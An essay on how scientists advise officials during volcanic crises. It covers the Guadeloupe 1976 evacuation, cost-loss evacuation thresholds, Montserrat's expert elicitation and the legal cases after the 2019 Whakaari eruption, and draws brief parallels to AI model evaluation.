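Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Institute of Earth Physics in Paris, told the prefect in July that there was no magma and little danger, and then left for Ecuador. On 10 August John Tomblin, a volcanologist from Trinidad who came at Tazieff's suggestion, estimated a 25 per cent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 per cent chance of a large eruption, or one in eight overall. Two days later some scientists reported that 40 per cent of the ash was fresh glass, a sign of new magma. On 15 August Tomblin, the head of the local observatory and Robert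 Brousse, who led the government's scientific committee, told officials that the process was irreversible. The prefect ordered the evacuation of a zone of 73,600 people, about 2,000 of whom refused to go.

The next day Brousse predicted an explosion of 30 megatons, and the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. A day later an explosion injured him at the summit, but he still said that people could safely return to work during the day. In September a laboratory at Los Alamos found no fresh glass in the ash from July. The Paris institute nevertheless dismissed Tazieff from his post in October. In November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation but judged that people could return. Its members included Franco Barberi, later one of the L'Aquila defendants. The evacuation ended on 15 December, after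 four months.

The volcano exploded 26 times and killed nobody. The glass had come from an eruption in about 1530. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of the evacuation at about 60 per cent of the island's annual GDP, excluding livestock and uninsured belongings. The evacuation also contributed to the banana port's move to another town, which ruined much of Basse-Terre's economy. Many people on the island still think the evacuation was unnecessary and that officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons.

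### What the evidence supported

In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) tried to work out what a careful adviser could have concluded from the evidence available in 1976. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to observable signs, such as earthquakes. For each link, seven volcanologists estimated how probable the sign was with and without the condition. A computer then used these estimates and the observed signs to calculate the probability of an eruption in the next three months.

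A simple calculation shows the mistake in interpreting the glass. Suppose the chance of magma is 25 per cent, as Tomblin thought, and that scientists would report fresh glass 80 per cent of the time if magma were present and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, because old glass can look new. A report of fresh glass then raises the chance of magma to 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), or about 57 per cent. An expert who assumes that nobody could mistake old glass for new would conclude that magma was certainly there.

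The network gave about a 50 per cent probability of no eruption and about a 40 per cent probability of a magmatic eruption for 31 August 1976, the height of the crisis. So the evidence supported neither Tazieff's confidence nor the prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible.

The 40 per cent estimate is less certain than that conclusion. The experts knew what had happened, they met for only two days, and Hincks and colleagues admit that some of their probabilities may be too high. The mistaken glass report was also one of the inputs for 31 August, although the network allowed for errors of that kind. But even Tomblin's estimate, made before anyone had reported fresh glass, was one in eight. That is a high chance of a disaster on the scale of 1902, although the most likely outcome was still that nothing much would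 happen.

### The cost-loss rule

Whether a one-in-eight chance justifies an evacuation depends on the cost of evacuating and the losses it would prevent. Warner Marzocchi, the seismologist who criticised the L'Aquila verdict, and Gordon Woo, a catastrophe-risk analyst, wrote in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (2007) that a few individuals usually make this decision subjectively, with little quantitative support. Their *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009) applies the cost-loss rule to volcanoes so that officials could set a threshold for evacuation in advance.

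Suppose that protecting people costs C whether or not the volcano erupts, and that an eruption without protection causes a loss L. If P is the probability of an eruption, the expected loss from doing nothing is P × L. An official who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore act when C is less than P × L, that is, when P is greater than C/L.

That version assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. An evacuation doesn't, because most people near a volcano would survive an eruption anyway and some would not get out in time. Woo (2008) therefore expressed the threshold in terms of E, the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation. If evacuating one person costs R and the authorities are willing to pay V to save one life, evacuating N people costs N × R and avoids a loss of N × E × V. N cancels out, so the threshold becomes R/(E × V).

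For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo set R, the cost of evacuating one person, at 8,000 euros, about three months of Italian GDP per person, and V, the value of a life saved, at 800,000 euros. Evacuating a town of 100,000 people would then cost 800 million euros. If an eruption would kill one resident in ten unless they were evacuated, the evacuation would save 10,000 lives, valued at 8 billion euros, so the threshold probability of eruption is 10 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the evacuation would avoid an expected loss of 400 million euros, which is less than it costs. At 15 per cent it would avoid 1.2 billion, so the official should order it.

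If the roads jam and half of those 10,000 people die on the way out, the evacuation costs as much as before but avoids only 4 billion euros of loss, so the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. If a pyroclastic flow would kill everyone who stayed in a small area, E is 1 there and the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Officials can therefore reasonably evacuate one village but not the next on the same forecast, or move frail people first because a larger share of them would die.

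Officials are often tempted to wait for the next scientific bulletin before ordering an evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo compare the cost saved by waiting if the threat fades with the lives lost if it grows and people can no longer leave in time. With an evacuation threshold of 10 per cent and a threat equally likely to rise or fall, officials should evacuate at once if waiting would trap more than another tenth of the population.

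These thresholds are far below the confidence that scientists usually want before they commit themselves. Marzocchi and Woo observe that a volcanologist may consider a 5 per cent chance of a pyroclastic flow too low to act on, whereas a resident may find it intolerable. Because the thresholds are so low, an official who uses the rule properly will raise many false alarms.

### What the formula leaves out

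Marzocchi and Woo derived V, the value of a life, from an Italian scheme that offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros a person, to move away from Vesuvius. They estimated that a resident had about a 1 per cent chance of dying in an eruption over 40 years. Dividing 8,600 euros by 1 per cent gives 860,000 euros. But the payment was a subsidy, which the government may have set by what it could afford. Residents had no say in the amount and were not asked how much they valued their lives.

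A rough calculation for Guadeloupe shows that the choice of V can determine whether an evacuation passes the cost-benefit test. The evacuation cost about 342 million dollars in 1976 money. If the chance of a magmatic eruption was 40 per cent, and one evacuee in ten would have died without the order, the expected saving was about 2,900 lives, at roughly 116,000 dollars each. With Tomblin's probability of one in eight, the cost per life rises to about 370,000 dollars. Marzocchi and Woo's value for Vesuvius is about 25 times GDP per person. The equivalent for Guadeloupe would have been around 45,000 dollars, so the evacuation would have failed the test at either probability. GDP per person in France as a whole was about four times higher, which gives a value of about 180,000 dollars. With that value, the evacuation passes at 40 per cent and fails at one in eight. The evacuees were French citizens,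 and volcanologists could not tell the prefect which income to use.

The same figures suggest that Marzocchi and Woo's estimate of the cost, three months' income per evacuee, is too low for a small economy. The four-month evacuation on Guadeloupe cost more than two years' income per evacuee, because it damaged businesses and farms that did not recover when people returned. The prefect could not have known this in August, but planners can now take it into account.

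The formula also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them. It uses only the average loss, so it does not distinguish a farmer who loses a herd from a civil servant who keeps a salary. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that giving evacuees food or an allowance lowers the cost of evacuation and therefore the threshold. Strictly, an allowance only moves the cost from the evacuee to the taxpayer. Fairness may still be a good reason to evacuate earlier when evacuees receive an allowance, but the formula has no term for it.

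Finally, the rule considers each alarm in isolation. People who have evacuated for two false alarms may refuse the third time, and Marzocchi and Woo accept that the threshold rises if many people resist. An official following the rule would then warn later, when the public was already less willing to leave. Marzocchi and Woo acknowledge that false alarms reduce scientists' credibility and recommend public education as the remedy. Guadeloupe gives little reason to expect that education alone will work, since the distrust there has lasted for decades.

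### Montserrat and the use of expert elicitation

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory of about 10,000 people, began to erupt on 18 July 1995. Scientists had no record of an earlier eruption there. They also had Guadeloupe in mind, and in 1996 the Los Angeles Times article *Volcanoes: Eruption Roulette* reported that events on Montserrat might follow the same course as those on Guadeloupe.

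Willy Aspinall, a British risk scientist who had worked on the Guadeloupe problem, organised the scientists' judgements through expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. In *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (2013), he says that the experience of 1976 prompted this approach, which scientists on Montserrat used for sixteen years. During the crisis, a panel could answer a well-chosen question in about an hour, and the analysts needed about another hour to process the answers.

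The panel used the Classical Model, a five-step method that the mathematician Roger Cooke published in 1991. It gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they are.

1. Each expert answers test questions whose true answers the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. For each question she gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being above the truth, a middle value that is as likely to be too high as too low, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance of being below the truth.
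2. The organiser computes a calibration score. If an expert judges her uncertainty well, then on 20 questions about one true answer should fall below her low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from that pattern at least as much by luck.
3. The organiser computes an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. An expert whose ranges cover about a quarter of the plausible values scores roughly 1. If they cover a tenth, she scores about 1.8.
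4. The organiser multiplies the two scores and scales the products so that they add up to 100 per cent. These are the experts' weights. He can also set a minimum calibration score and exclude anyone below it.
5. The experts answer the real questions, and the organiser combines their answers using the weights.

Suppose three experts each answer 20 test questions with a range, then estimate the chance of a large collapse of the volcano's lava dome in the next six months. For each expert, the correct answers that fall outside her range are split equally above and below it.

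| Expert | True answers outside her range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 75% | 20% |
| B | 6 of 20 | 0.105 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 23% | 10% |
| C | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.6 | 0.016 | 2% | 70% |

The weighted estimate is about 19 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for a simple average. Expert C gives the most precise answers but has almost no influence on it, because the truth was so often outside her ranges. A panel that deferred to its most confident member would have followed her.

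The method has a weak point in its first step, which assumes that someone who judges her uncertainty well on questions with known answers will also do so for an eruption that has not happened. This is hard to check for rare events. The method is also fairly demanding, according to Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Hincks and colleagues used Aspinall's procedure for their reanalysis of Guadeloupe but gave all seven experts equal weights, because the group was small and its members had very different specialisms.

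AI evaluators could use most of this method. They can't test experts on past AI catastrophes, but they could ask experts to predict how a model will score on tests that nobody has run yet, then weight each expert's judgements of larger risks by how accurate those predictions turn out to be.

*Risk assessment case history* reports that the Montserrat panel used monitoring data, experience of similar volcanoes and computer models of the hazards as well as the pooled probabilities. Analysts combined the forecasts with census figures and simulated many possible futures, counting the deaths in each. From these simulations they estimated the risk to an individual in a given place and the chance that many people would die at once.

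### How the advice reached officials

Montserrat had an elected government, but London appointed the governor, who coordinated the British response on the island. British aid paid for nearly everything. *An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999), which reviewed the system for the UK's Department for International Development, found that before the eruption the region's chief volcano scientist had advised only Montserrat's chief minister. A 1987 report on the danger to the capital, Plymouth, had made no impression on the authorities.

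After the eruption began, scientists set up the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, whose staff turned their judgements into alert levels and risk maps for officials. From 1996 the maps divided the island into small zones, some closed and others open under various conditions. The scientists redrew the maps often, and police guarded the boundaries. Clay and colleagues say the zoning traded off risk against short-term economic and social advantages.

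The scientists were therefore drawing boundaries that determined whether families could sleep at home. Officials remained responsible for adopting and enforcing the zones, but nobody could tell from a map how much of a boundary was based on geology and how much on a judgement about farms and jobs.

The panel's figures reached London regularly only later. In July and August 1997 the observatory organised its first elicitation among a wider group of scientists, which led to a warning about the risk of living in the town of Salem. Six-monthly assessments began in December. People had already died by the time the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer for England and Wales reviewed the advice. The two officials agreed that people could stay in the north of the island, but urged everyone to leave the central zone because of the health risk from ash.

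### 25 June 1997

At about 12.55 p.m. on 25 June 1997, a pyroclastic flow started from the lava dome, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Pyroclastic Flow Activity on 25 June 1997*. It destroyed several villages and killed 19 people.

About 80 people were inside the closed zones on 25 June 1997, despite efforts by officials and scientists to keep them out. *Eyewitness accounts of the 25 June 1997 pyroclastic flows* suggests that many had grown used to the flows and become overconfident. The victims listed in Discover MNI's *Bells to Ring Today in Memory of the 19 Lost* include farmers in the fields, elderly residents at home, airport workers, and a 23-year-old woman who died with her three-month-old son.

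Clay and colleagues blame the eruption's slow build-up for part of this. Officials and residents came to accept a level of danger that they would have refused if it had appeared all at once. Some people also expected scientists to predict exactly when an eruption would happen, and took a long quiet period as a reason to ignore instructions.

The island's airport was still open, although it lay in the volcano's path. Observatory scientists had warned of a serious risk there, and in the worst case people would have had as little as 90 seconds to escape. When the authorities kept it open despite this warning, the scientists felt bound to help and stationed staff there to confirm from moment to moment that it was safe. The flow stopped within 100 metres of the airport, and everyone there got out. Clay and colleagues attribute this partly to a late, minor change at the summit that sent the flow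 along a longer route. By stationing staff there, the scientists may have saved lives, but they also made it easier to run the airport in a place they thought too dangerous.

### The inquest

The coroner, Rhys Burriss, held an inquest with a jury and gave his conclusions on 31 December 1998. The Government of Montserrat's *The 22nd Anniversary of the Fatal volcanic eruption of June 25, 1997* (2019), a speech by Donaldson Romeo, the premier at the time of the speech, quotes them. According to Romeo, the coroner found that the British and Montserrat governments had contributed to 11 of the deaths because they had not given farmers other land in the safe part of the island, conditions in the public shelters were so bad that many people preferred the danger zone, and the airport had stayed open below an increasingly active volcano. Burriss called the British response "unimaginative, grudging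 and tardy".

He also reported his concerns to the House of Commons International Development Committee and to Montserrat's government, according to Romeo's 2005 letter to Tony Blair, which is reproduced in ZJB Radio's *Premier Donaldson Romeo Releases 2005 Letter to Former UK Prime Minister* (2018). Romeo had campaigned for years for more British money, so he had a reason to choose the harshest passages. But other evidence supports the main points. Clay and colleagues found that as many as 1,600 people were living in basic shelters with little privacy in August 1997. They concluded that officials had kept using the airport and Plymouth because there were no safer facilities in the north. An opposition member raised the airport finding in Montserrat's parliament as recently as July 2025, according to Discover MNI's *Premier Meade Summarises Key Lessons Montserrat Learned from Lives Lost*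 (2025).

An inquest establishes how people died but does not convict anyone or award compensation. The findings that Romeo quoted concerned how the two governments had handled farmland, shelters and the airport. None of them faulted the scientists' forecasts, in sharp contrast with the first verdict at L'Aquila. One reason is that the scientists had warned of the danger and officials had closed the zone, though some of the people who died there could hardly afford to follow the warning.

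The cost-loss rule takes the cost of leaving as given, but for a farmer on Montserrat that cost depended on whether a government had found him a field in the north. Spending on land and decent shelters would have lowered the probability threshold for closing an area and made people more likely to obey.

### The volcanologists' own guidance

The International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI) has published guidance, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki, Barberi and colleagues, 1999), which is mainly concerned with friction among scientists. It advises them to "speak publicly with a single scientific voice", especially about forecasts, warnings and disagreements. Visiting scientists should ask whether the local team wants help, and go ahead only if it genuinely does.

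On Guadeloupe, a rule like this would have kept Tazieff and Brousse from arguing through the newspapers, but it would not have ensured that the single official message was right. The government's committee was Brousse's, he was expecting 30 megatons, and the doubters turned out to be right about the glass. At L'Aquila the public heard essentially one official message, and it was false. A single message is safer if it includes the disagreement, for instance by saying that most of the panel put the chance between 5 and 20 per cent and one member put it at 70. Elicitation makes that easy, because the organiser has everyone's figures.

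Geist and Garcia, in *Role of science and independent research during volcanic eruptions*, objected that the 1999 report gave too little weight to research and might encourage an "artificial distinction" between monitoring, hazard assessment and basic science. They feared that official teams would shut out independent scientists. The association's subcommittee thanked them in its *Reply* (2000) and asked readers to compare their objections with the report itself. The dispute matters for advice as well as research because outsiders are often the people most willing to tell an official team that it has made a mistake.

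IAVCEI returned to the subject in 2016, after the L'Aquila trials. The matters it listed for discussion included how far scientists should take part in officials' decisions, how far they are liable for the outcome, and how well they describe uncertainty. It advises scientists to state how uncertain their forecasts are and leave the decision to evacuate to the authorities. Komorowski and colleagues also hold that calling an evacuation is not the scientists' responsibility. The international commission on L'Aquila had recommended a similar separation of roles.

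### Can advice be separated from decisions?

The case for separating eruption forecasts from evacuation decisions is that they need different kinds of authority. A volcanologist knows more than a minister about volcanoes, but has no special right to decide how many lost harvests are acceptable to save one life. Separation also leaves a record of who decided what, which Marzocchi and Woo argue would be particularly useful in an inquiry into a false alarm.

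The scientist's probability already depends on choices, most obviously the time window. Hincks and colleagues forecast eruptions over three months, while the Montserrat scientists first used six months and later usually twelve. If the danger stays constant, a 40 per cent chance over three months is the same as about 4 per cent over a week, or 64 per cent over six months. An official with a threshold of 10 per cent would evacuate on the three-month figure but not on the weekly one. Hincks and colleagues chose three months partly because it suited emergency decisions. That was sensible, but it means they had the decision in mind when they designed the forecast.

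Similar choices arise over which outcomes count as an eruption, how large the zones on the map should be, and whether scientists report the middle or the pessimistic end of their estimates. Each choice can move a figure across a threshold. A scientist who knows the threshold also knows which decision will follow from reporting 9 per cent or 11 per cent.

Officials can also push the decision back onto scientists. In May 1976 the French president visited Guadeloupe and asked for a policy of zero risk. This was a clear political choice, but it set the probability threshold for evacuation at zero. Any scientist who could not rule out a disaster then had, in effect, the power to order an evacuation. Nobody can rule out an eruption of an active volcano, so only someone willing to claim more certainty than he had, as Tazieff was, could have spared the prefect from evacuating.

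These objections show that the line can't be clean, but it is still worth drawing. Scientists can report the chance of the event over a week, three months and a year side by side, and say who defined the event. Officials can set the threshold and the time window together before a crisis, when nobody yet knows whom the choice will favour. If scientists draw a zone boundary for economic reasons, they can say so on the map. Advisers would still make some value judgements, but they would make fewer of them and make them openly, and someone else could overrule them.

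The same applies when a developer asks an AI evaluator whether a model is "safe to release". The answer depends on a probability, a time window, a definition of harm and a threshold for acceptable risk. The evaluator can estimate the probability of a stated harm over a stated period, and ask the developer to put its threshold in writing before it sees her estimate.

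## The Whakaari eruption of 2019 and the prosecution of advisers

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano 48 kilometres off the coast of New Zealand's North Island. Companies had been taking tourists into its crater for about thirty years when it erupted at 2.11 p.m. on 9 December 2019. A steam explosion threw ash, gas and rock into the air, and a pyroclastic flow covered the crater floor in less than a minute. Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died and 25 suffered serious injuries.

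The scientists who monitored Whakaari published regular observations and left decisions about access to others, much as volcanologists' guidance recommends. Nobody closed Whakaari, whereas officials had closed the danger zone on Montserrat. WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, later prosecuted thirteen parties, including the scientists' employer and the national emergency agency. The courts had to decide whether an organisation that only gives advice owes a safety duty to the people whose lives may depend on that advice.

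### The alert level

GNS Science, a state-owned research institute, monitors New Zealand's volcanoes and gives each one a Volcanic Alert Level from 0 (no unrest) to 5 (major eruption). Its staff reviewed Whakaari's level at weekly meetings and published it on GeoNet, the institute's hazard website. Whakaari is so active that its level never falls below 1.

The Volcanic Alert Level describes a volcano's current activity, and GNS does not tie it to any probability of eruption. But in *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (High Court of New Zealand, 2025), Justice Moore noted that a rise from 1 to 2 implies that an eruption has become more likely, though nobody states by how much. People who know this can easily assume that a low or falling level means they are safe.

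That assumption was wrong at least twice on Whakaari. At about ten at night on 27 April 2016, the volcano erupted at level 1, which stands for minor unrest, and a pyroclastic flow covered 95 per cent of the tourist trail along the crater floor. Nobody died because nobody was there. (Japan's Mount Ontake had also erupted at its lowest alert level, in 2014.) On 12 December 2019, three days after the fatal eruption, GNS lowered the level to 2 while putting the chance of another eruption in the next 24 hours at 50 to 60 per cent. In GNS Science's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019), the volcanologist Geoff Kilgour said it was crucial for the public to understand that the level "is not a forecasting tool".

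Level 2 had also been in force on the morning of 9 December, when seven tours visited the island. The same level therefore applied on a day when tour companies saw no reason to cancel and on a day when scientists thought an eruption was more likely than not.

Officials had nevertheless built procedures around the alert level. The regional civil defence group's response plan for Whakaari listed what to do at each level when GNS issued a bulletin. Under an agreement between GNS and the emergency agency, "business as usual" applied while a volcano's status was unchanged. This was convenient because everyone could see when the level changed. But a steam eruption can occur without any change in level, as happened in 2016.

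### One bulletin with two messages

GNS also published bulletins to explain the level. On 18 November 2019 it raised Whakaari's level from 1 to 2 and wrote that the volcano might be entering a period when eruptions were more likely than normal. The same day, a GNS volcanologist told Radio New Zealand that tour groups could still visit. A GNS volcanologist also told the emergency agency's duty officer that the increase in activity was "very small" and that there was "no higher risk for people visiting the Island". The duty officer advised that no action was needed.

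The last bulletin before the eruption, GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019), came out on 3 December. It described jets of steam and gas throwing mud 20 to 30 metres above a vent on the far side of the crater lake. While the activity stayed there, GNS wrote, "the current level of activity does not pose a direct hazard to visitors". In the next paragraph, GNS warned that Whakaari "may be entering a period" in which eruptions were "more likely than normal". The bulletin ended by reminding readers that eruptions could come with little or no warning.

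The two statements are consistent, because one is about mud that was already falling a safe distance away and the other is about a possible future eruption. A volcanologist would notice the words "current" and "direct", but a tour manager deciding whether to sail the next day could more easily miss them, and the reassuring sentence was the only one that mentioned visitors.

The warning was also hard to use. "More likely than normal" could mean twice as likely or a hundred times as likely, and GNS did not say how likely an eruption normally was. GNS compared the readings with those of 2011 to 2016, a more active period. A company that had run tours throughout those years could find the comparison reassuring.

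According to Tourism Ticker's October 2026 report on the inquest into the deaths, White Island Tours, which carried most of the visitors, had taken the bulletin as reassurance that its tours could continue. Tim Barrow, a former director of the helicopter company Volcanic Air Safaris, accepted that his firm had relied too heavily on the alert levels. "With the benefit of hindsight, we got that wrong," he said. Both companies had pleaded guilty to safety offences and had an interest in sharing the blame, but their reading of the bulletin is believable because GNS staff had told journalists and officials much the same thing two weeks earlier.

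In May 2019, a more specific message had led White Island Tours to cancel that day's tours, after GNS told the company directly about a swarm of earthquakes near the island.

On the evening of 8 December, instruments recorded a large spike in seismic energy. Stephen Sparks, a volcanologist who gave evidence for WorkSafe, considered it a sign that an eruption had become more likely. The next day GNS drafted a bulletin that dropped the words "may be" and stated that the volcano "is entering" a period of more likely eruptions. GNS had not published it when the volcano erupted at 2.11 p.m.

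### What GNS told its own staff

GNS assessed the risk before each trip its scientists made to Whakaari and, if necessary, set an exclusion zone. Its internal maps showed the zone as a ring around the crater lake, and staff needed a particular colleague's approval to enter the zone. The ring extended 220 metres from the crater rim on 30 September 2019 and 520 metres by early December.

The tours went to the edge of the lake, so in the days before the eruption tourists were walking over ground that GNS's own volcanologists needed special permission to enter. Professor Procter, a volcanologist who testified at the trial, said the maps showed that GNS knew the risk was increasing and had a clear way of showing it to its staff. He thought the information would have been "very useful" to the tour operators, the emergency agency and the company that managed the island.

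GNS had some reason to apply a stricter limit to its staff than to tourists. Employers have a legal duty to protect their workers, and scientists who return many times accumulate risk. In 2016 a WorkSafe official wrote that GNS's decision to stop sending its workers did not necessarily mean the island was unsafe for tourists, who did different things there and would probably have different evacuation arrangements. But tour guides also returned day after day, and tourists knew less than volcanologists about what to do in an eruption.

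Richard Gibson, WorkSafe's health and safety expert, said that the risk had to be assessed for the visitor, the worker and society. An invented example shows why. Suppose the chance of an eruption on any given day is 1 in 1,000 and a visitor spends an hour in the crater. GNS assumed that 95 per cent of people caught in a pyroclastic flow would die, although about half of those on the island in 2019 survived. On GNS's assumption, the visitor's risk of dying is 0.001 × 1/24 × 0.95, or about 1 in 25,000. A guide who makes the same trip on 200 days a year has an annual risk of about 1 in 125. If groups are on the island for six hours on each of those days, the chance that an eruption catches one of them during the year is about 1 in 20.

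A tourist might reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 25,000, but few governments would knowingly accept a 1 in 20 chance each year of a mass-casualty disaster. GNS gave no probabilities in its bulletins, so nobody could work out either figure from them.

Separating advice from decisions left the tour companies to decide whether to land without the information they most needed. GNS could have kept the two separate and also published its map, explaining that the ring was for its own staff, because the companies would still have made the decision.

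An AI evaluator can leave the same gap. If its engineers will run a model only on computers cut off from the internet, a public report that calls the model's risk low should state this precaution and the reason for it.

### A chain of reliance

GNS was the source of volcanic expertise for almost everyone else. White Island Tours used it as a technical adviser. According to the response plan, all the operators combined GNS's advice with their own experience when deciding whether to land. The regional civil defence group had to consult GNS before advising the operators to stop. The island's owners, the Buttle family, ran it through Whakaari Management, which licensed the tours and by 2019 earned nearly NZ$1 million a year from them. In July 2019 the Buttle brothers asked GNS for its bulletins.

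Even the safety audit depended on GNS. Operators of "adventure activities" had to pass an audit by a firm that WorkSafe recognised, and White Island Tours passed in 2014 and 2017. The official review published by MBIE, the business ministry, found that the technical expert for the 2014 audit was a mountain guide with no knowledge of volcanic hazards. In 2017 WorkSafe accepted that the auditor did not need a volcano expert because GNS was already advising the company. So nobody independent of the company and GNS checked how the company managed the main danger. The helicopter companies had not been audited.

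GNS could not close the island. The Conversation's *Whakaari tragedy court case highlights just how complex it is to forecast* contrasts Whakaari, which was privately owned, with Mount Ruapehu, where the Department of Conservation quickly restricted access after GNS raised the alert level to 2. It was unclear who could restrict access to Whakaari. The civil defence group could advise operators to stop, and as a last resort it could seek a local emergency declaration, which would lapse after seven days unless renewed. The group's plan accepted that the risk might become too great, but set no probability threshold for this.

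Years before the eruption, Whakaari Management told the operators that GNS could produce a quantitative risk assessment for guided tours. Neither the operators nor Whakaari Management asked for one.

The agencies had a chance to notice the problem after the 2016 eruption. Nikki Kaye, the civil defence minister, was worried about visitors' safety, and officials met two days later. A WorkSafe official at the meeting wrote that it was held because of "the need to provide reassurance to Ministers" that the agencies could keep the public safe. That day the Director of Civil Defence told Kaye that there were "robust arrangements" for escalating the response during significant volcanic activity. The Director also wrote that the law gave adequate protection, although some risk always remained where hazards struck without warning.

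The 2016 eruption was that kind of hazard. It occurred at level 1, before any escalation, so the arrangements would not have saved people on the trail. As at L'Aquila, officials had decided on reassurance before they met. Justice Moore does not list GNS among those present.

### The charges against the emergency agency and GNS

WorkSafe laid its charges in November 2020 under the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. Section 36(1) requires a business, which can include a public body, to protect its own workers and others whose work it directs. Section 36(2) requires the business to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its work does not put "other persons" at risk. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a breach caused anyone's death.

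WorkSafe charged the National Emergency Management Agency with breaching section 36(2), alleging that the agency had not properly consulted GNS and Whakaari Management about the volcano and had not told the public about the risk. Judge Thomas dismissed the charge in May 2022 (*WorkSafe New Zealand v National Emergency Management Agency*, District Court of New Zealand). He ruled that the agency could not be prosecuted under this law and did not decide whether it had done its job well.

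Judge Thomas distinguished work activity, the process of carrying out work, from work product, its result. A surveyor's work activity causes harm if she drills a hole beside a footpath and a passer-by falls in, while her work product causes harm if she writes a bad report and a building later collapses. He held that section 36(2) covered only work activity. The agency had sent nobody to Whakaari, so its work activity had endangered nobody there.

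He read the Act this way partly because its main purpose is to protect workers and workplaces, and because Parliament had expressly extended it to public safety only for high-risk equipment. The Act also bans insurance against its fines, and he doubted that Parliament had meant to stop every supplier from insuring against the consequences of a faulty product. WorkSafe replied that a wider duty would still have limits, because an organisation had to do only what was foreseeable, practicable and within its influence and control. Judge Thomas answered that those limits apply only once an organisation owes a duty.

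GNS faced a similar charge relating to the public. After the emergency agency's success, GNS applied for dismissal. WorkSafe did not oppose the application and offered no evidence, according to a summary from the District Court of New Zealand (2022). Judge Thomas dismissed the charge on 6 October 2022. GNS Science said in *Primary charge dismissed* (2022) that the outcome was consistent with its view of its legal obligations. As a result, no criminal court has ruled on whether the bulletins were adequate.

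GNS still faced a charge over the helicopter pilots who flew its scientists to Whakaari and waited there while they worked. It pleaded guilty in May 2023. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (2024), Judge Thomas of the District Court of New Zealand found that GNS's internal risk assessments went "far beyond" what it published, and that it had no formal process for sharing them with pilots. Scientists and pilots talked before or during the trips, of which there were 25 in 2019, but kept no records, and GNS accepted that the pilots probably did not always hear everything.

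GNS argued that the pilots' companies had to assess the risks themselves. Judge Thomas gave this some weight, but less than he might have, because GNS knew that the companies might not be assessing risk as thoroughly as GNS did for its own scientists. The maximum fine was NZ$500,000. He set a starting point of NZ$90,000, took off 20 per cent for the guilty plea and 20 per cent for GNS's record and cooperation, and fined GNS NZ$54,000.

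GNS's only conviction concerned people the eruption did not hurt, because no pilot was working for GNS on the island when the volcano erupted. The pilots' companies also ran tours to Whakaari, so if GNS had formally given the pilots its assessments, the tour companies might have learned about the exclusion zones too.

### The island company's appeal

Whakaari Management was the only defendant convicted at trial. In October 2023 Judge Thomas found that it had managed or controlled the tour workplace and should have obtained expert advice on the risk, especially after the 2016 eruption. He later fined it NZ$1.045 million and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million to victims.

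Justice Moore quashed the conviction on 27 February 2025, mainly because the company had granted access to the island but had not managed or controlled the tours. He added that even if the company had owed a duty, it would not have breached it, because it could reasonably rely on public agencies. The civil defence group had a statutory duty to assess and manage the island's hazards. The agencies had allowed tours to continue after the 2016 eruption, knowing what it would have done in daytime. An auditor recognised by WorkSafe had twice passed the main operator. The judge thought that trusting these bodies could seem unreasonable only in hindsight, and WorkSafe's own experts had accepted that a layperson could reasonably rely on the audits.

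Justice Moore asked what the company could fairly assume, not whether anyone had assessed the total risk. That is a sensible test for a landowner with no volcanologists. But the agencies it relied on faced little risk of liability under the same Act, because the 2022 ruling protected advisers who stayed off the island. On this second ground, the company could be cleared because it had trusted public bodies, while the emergency agency had been cleared because it owed the tourists no duty. Justice Moore wrote that the 47 people should never have been on the island, and blamed "multiple systemic failures".

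The company argued that consulting GNS would have made no difference, since GNS was telling people in November 2019 that there was no higher risk. The judge rejected this argument, though the result did not depend on his view. He thought it too speculative to assume that GNS would have given the company the same answer. In his view, a proper risk assessment would probably have revealed the growing exclusion zones, and it was plausible that tours would have stopped after 2016. On this reasoning, a quick answer by telephone is much weaker evidence of what experts know than a commissioned assessment.

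WorkSafe said after the ruling that it was considering an appeal. Later in 2025, the law firm MinterEllison wrote in *Winds of change* that it understood WorkSafe had not appealed. WorkSafe now lists the conviction as overturned.

### Safe Business Solutions and the wider duty

A case about a traffic plan undid much of the protection advisers had gained in 2022. Safe Business Solutions, a health and safety consultancy paid to advise a haulage business in Taranaki, identified a "desperate need" for a traffic management plan at the client's new site and agreed to write one. Six months later it had not done so, and in August 2020 the bucket of an agricultural vehicle struck a worker, Grant Bowling, who suffered a traumatic brain injury. WorkSafe says the firm was the first consultancy to be sentenced under the 2015 Act.

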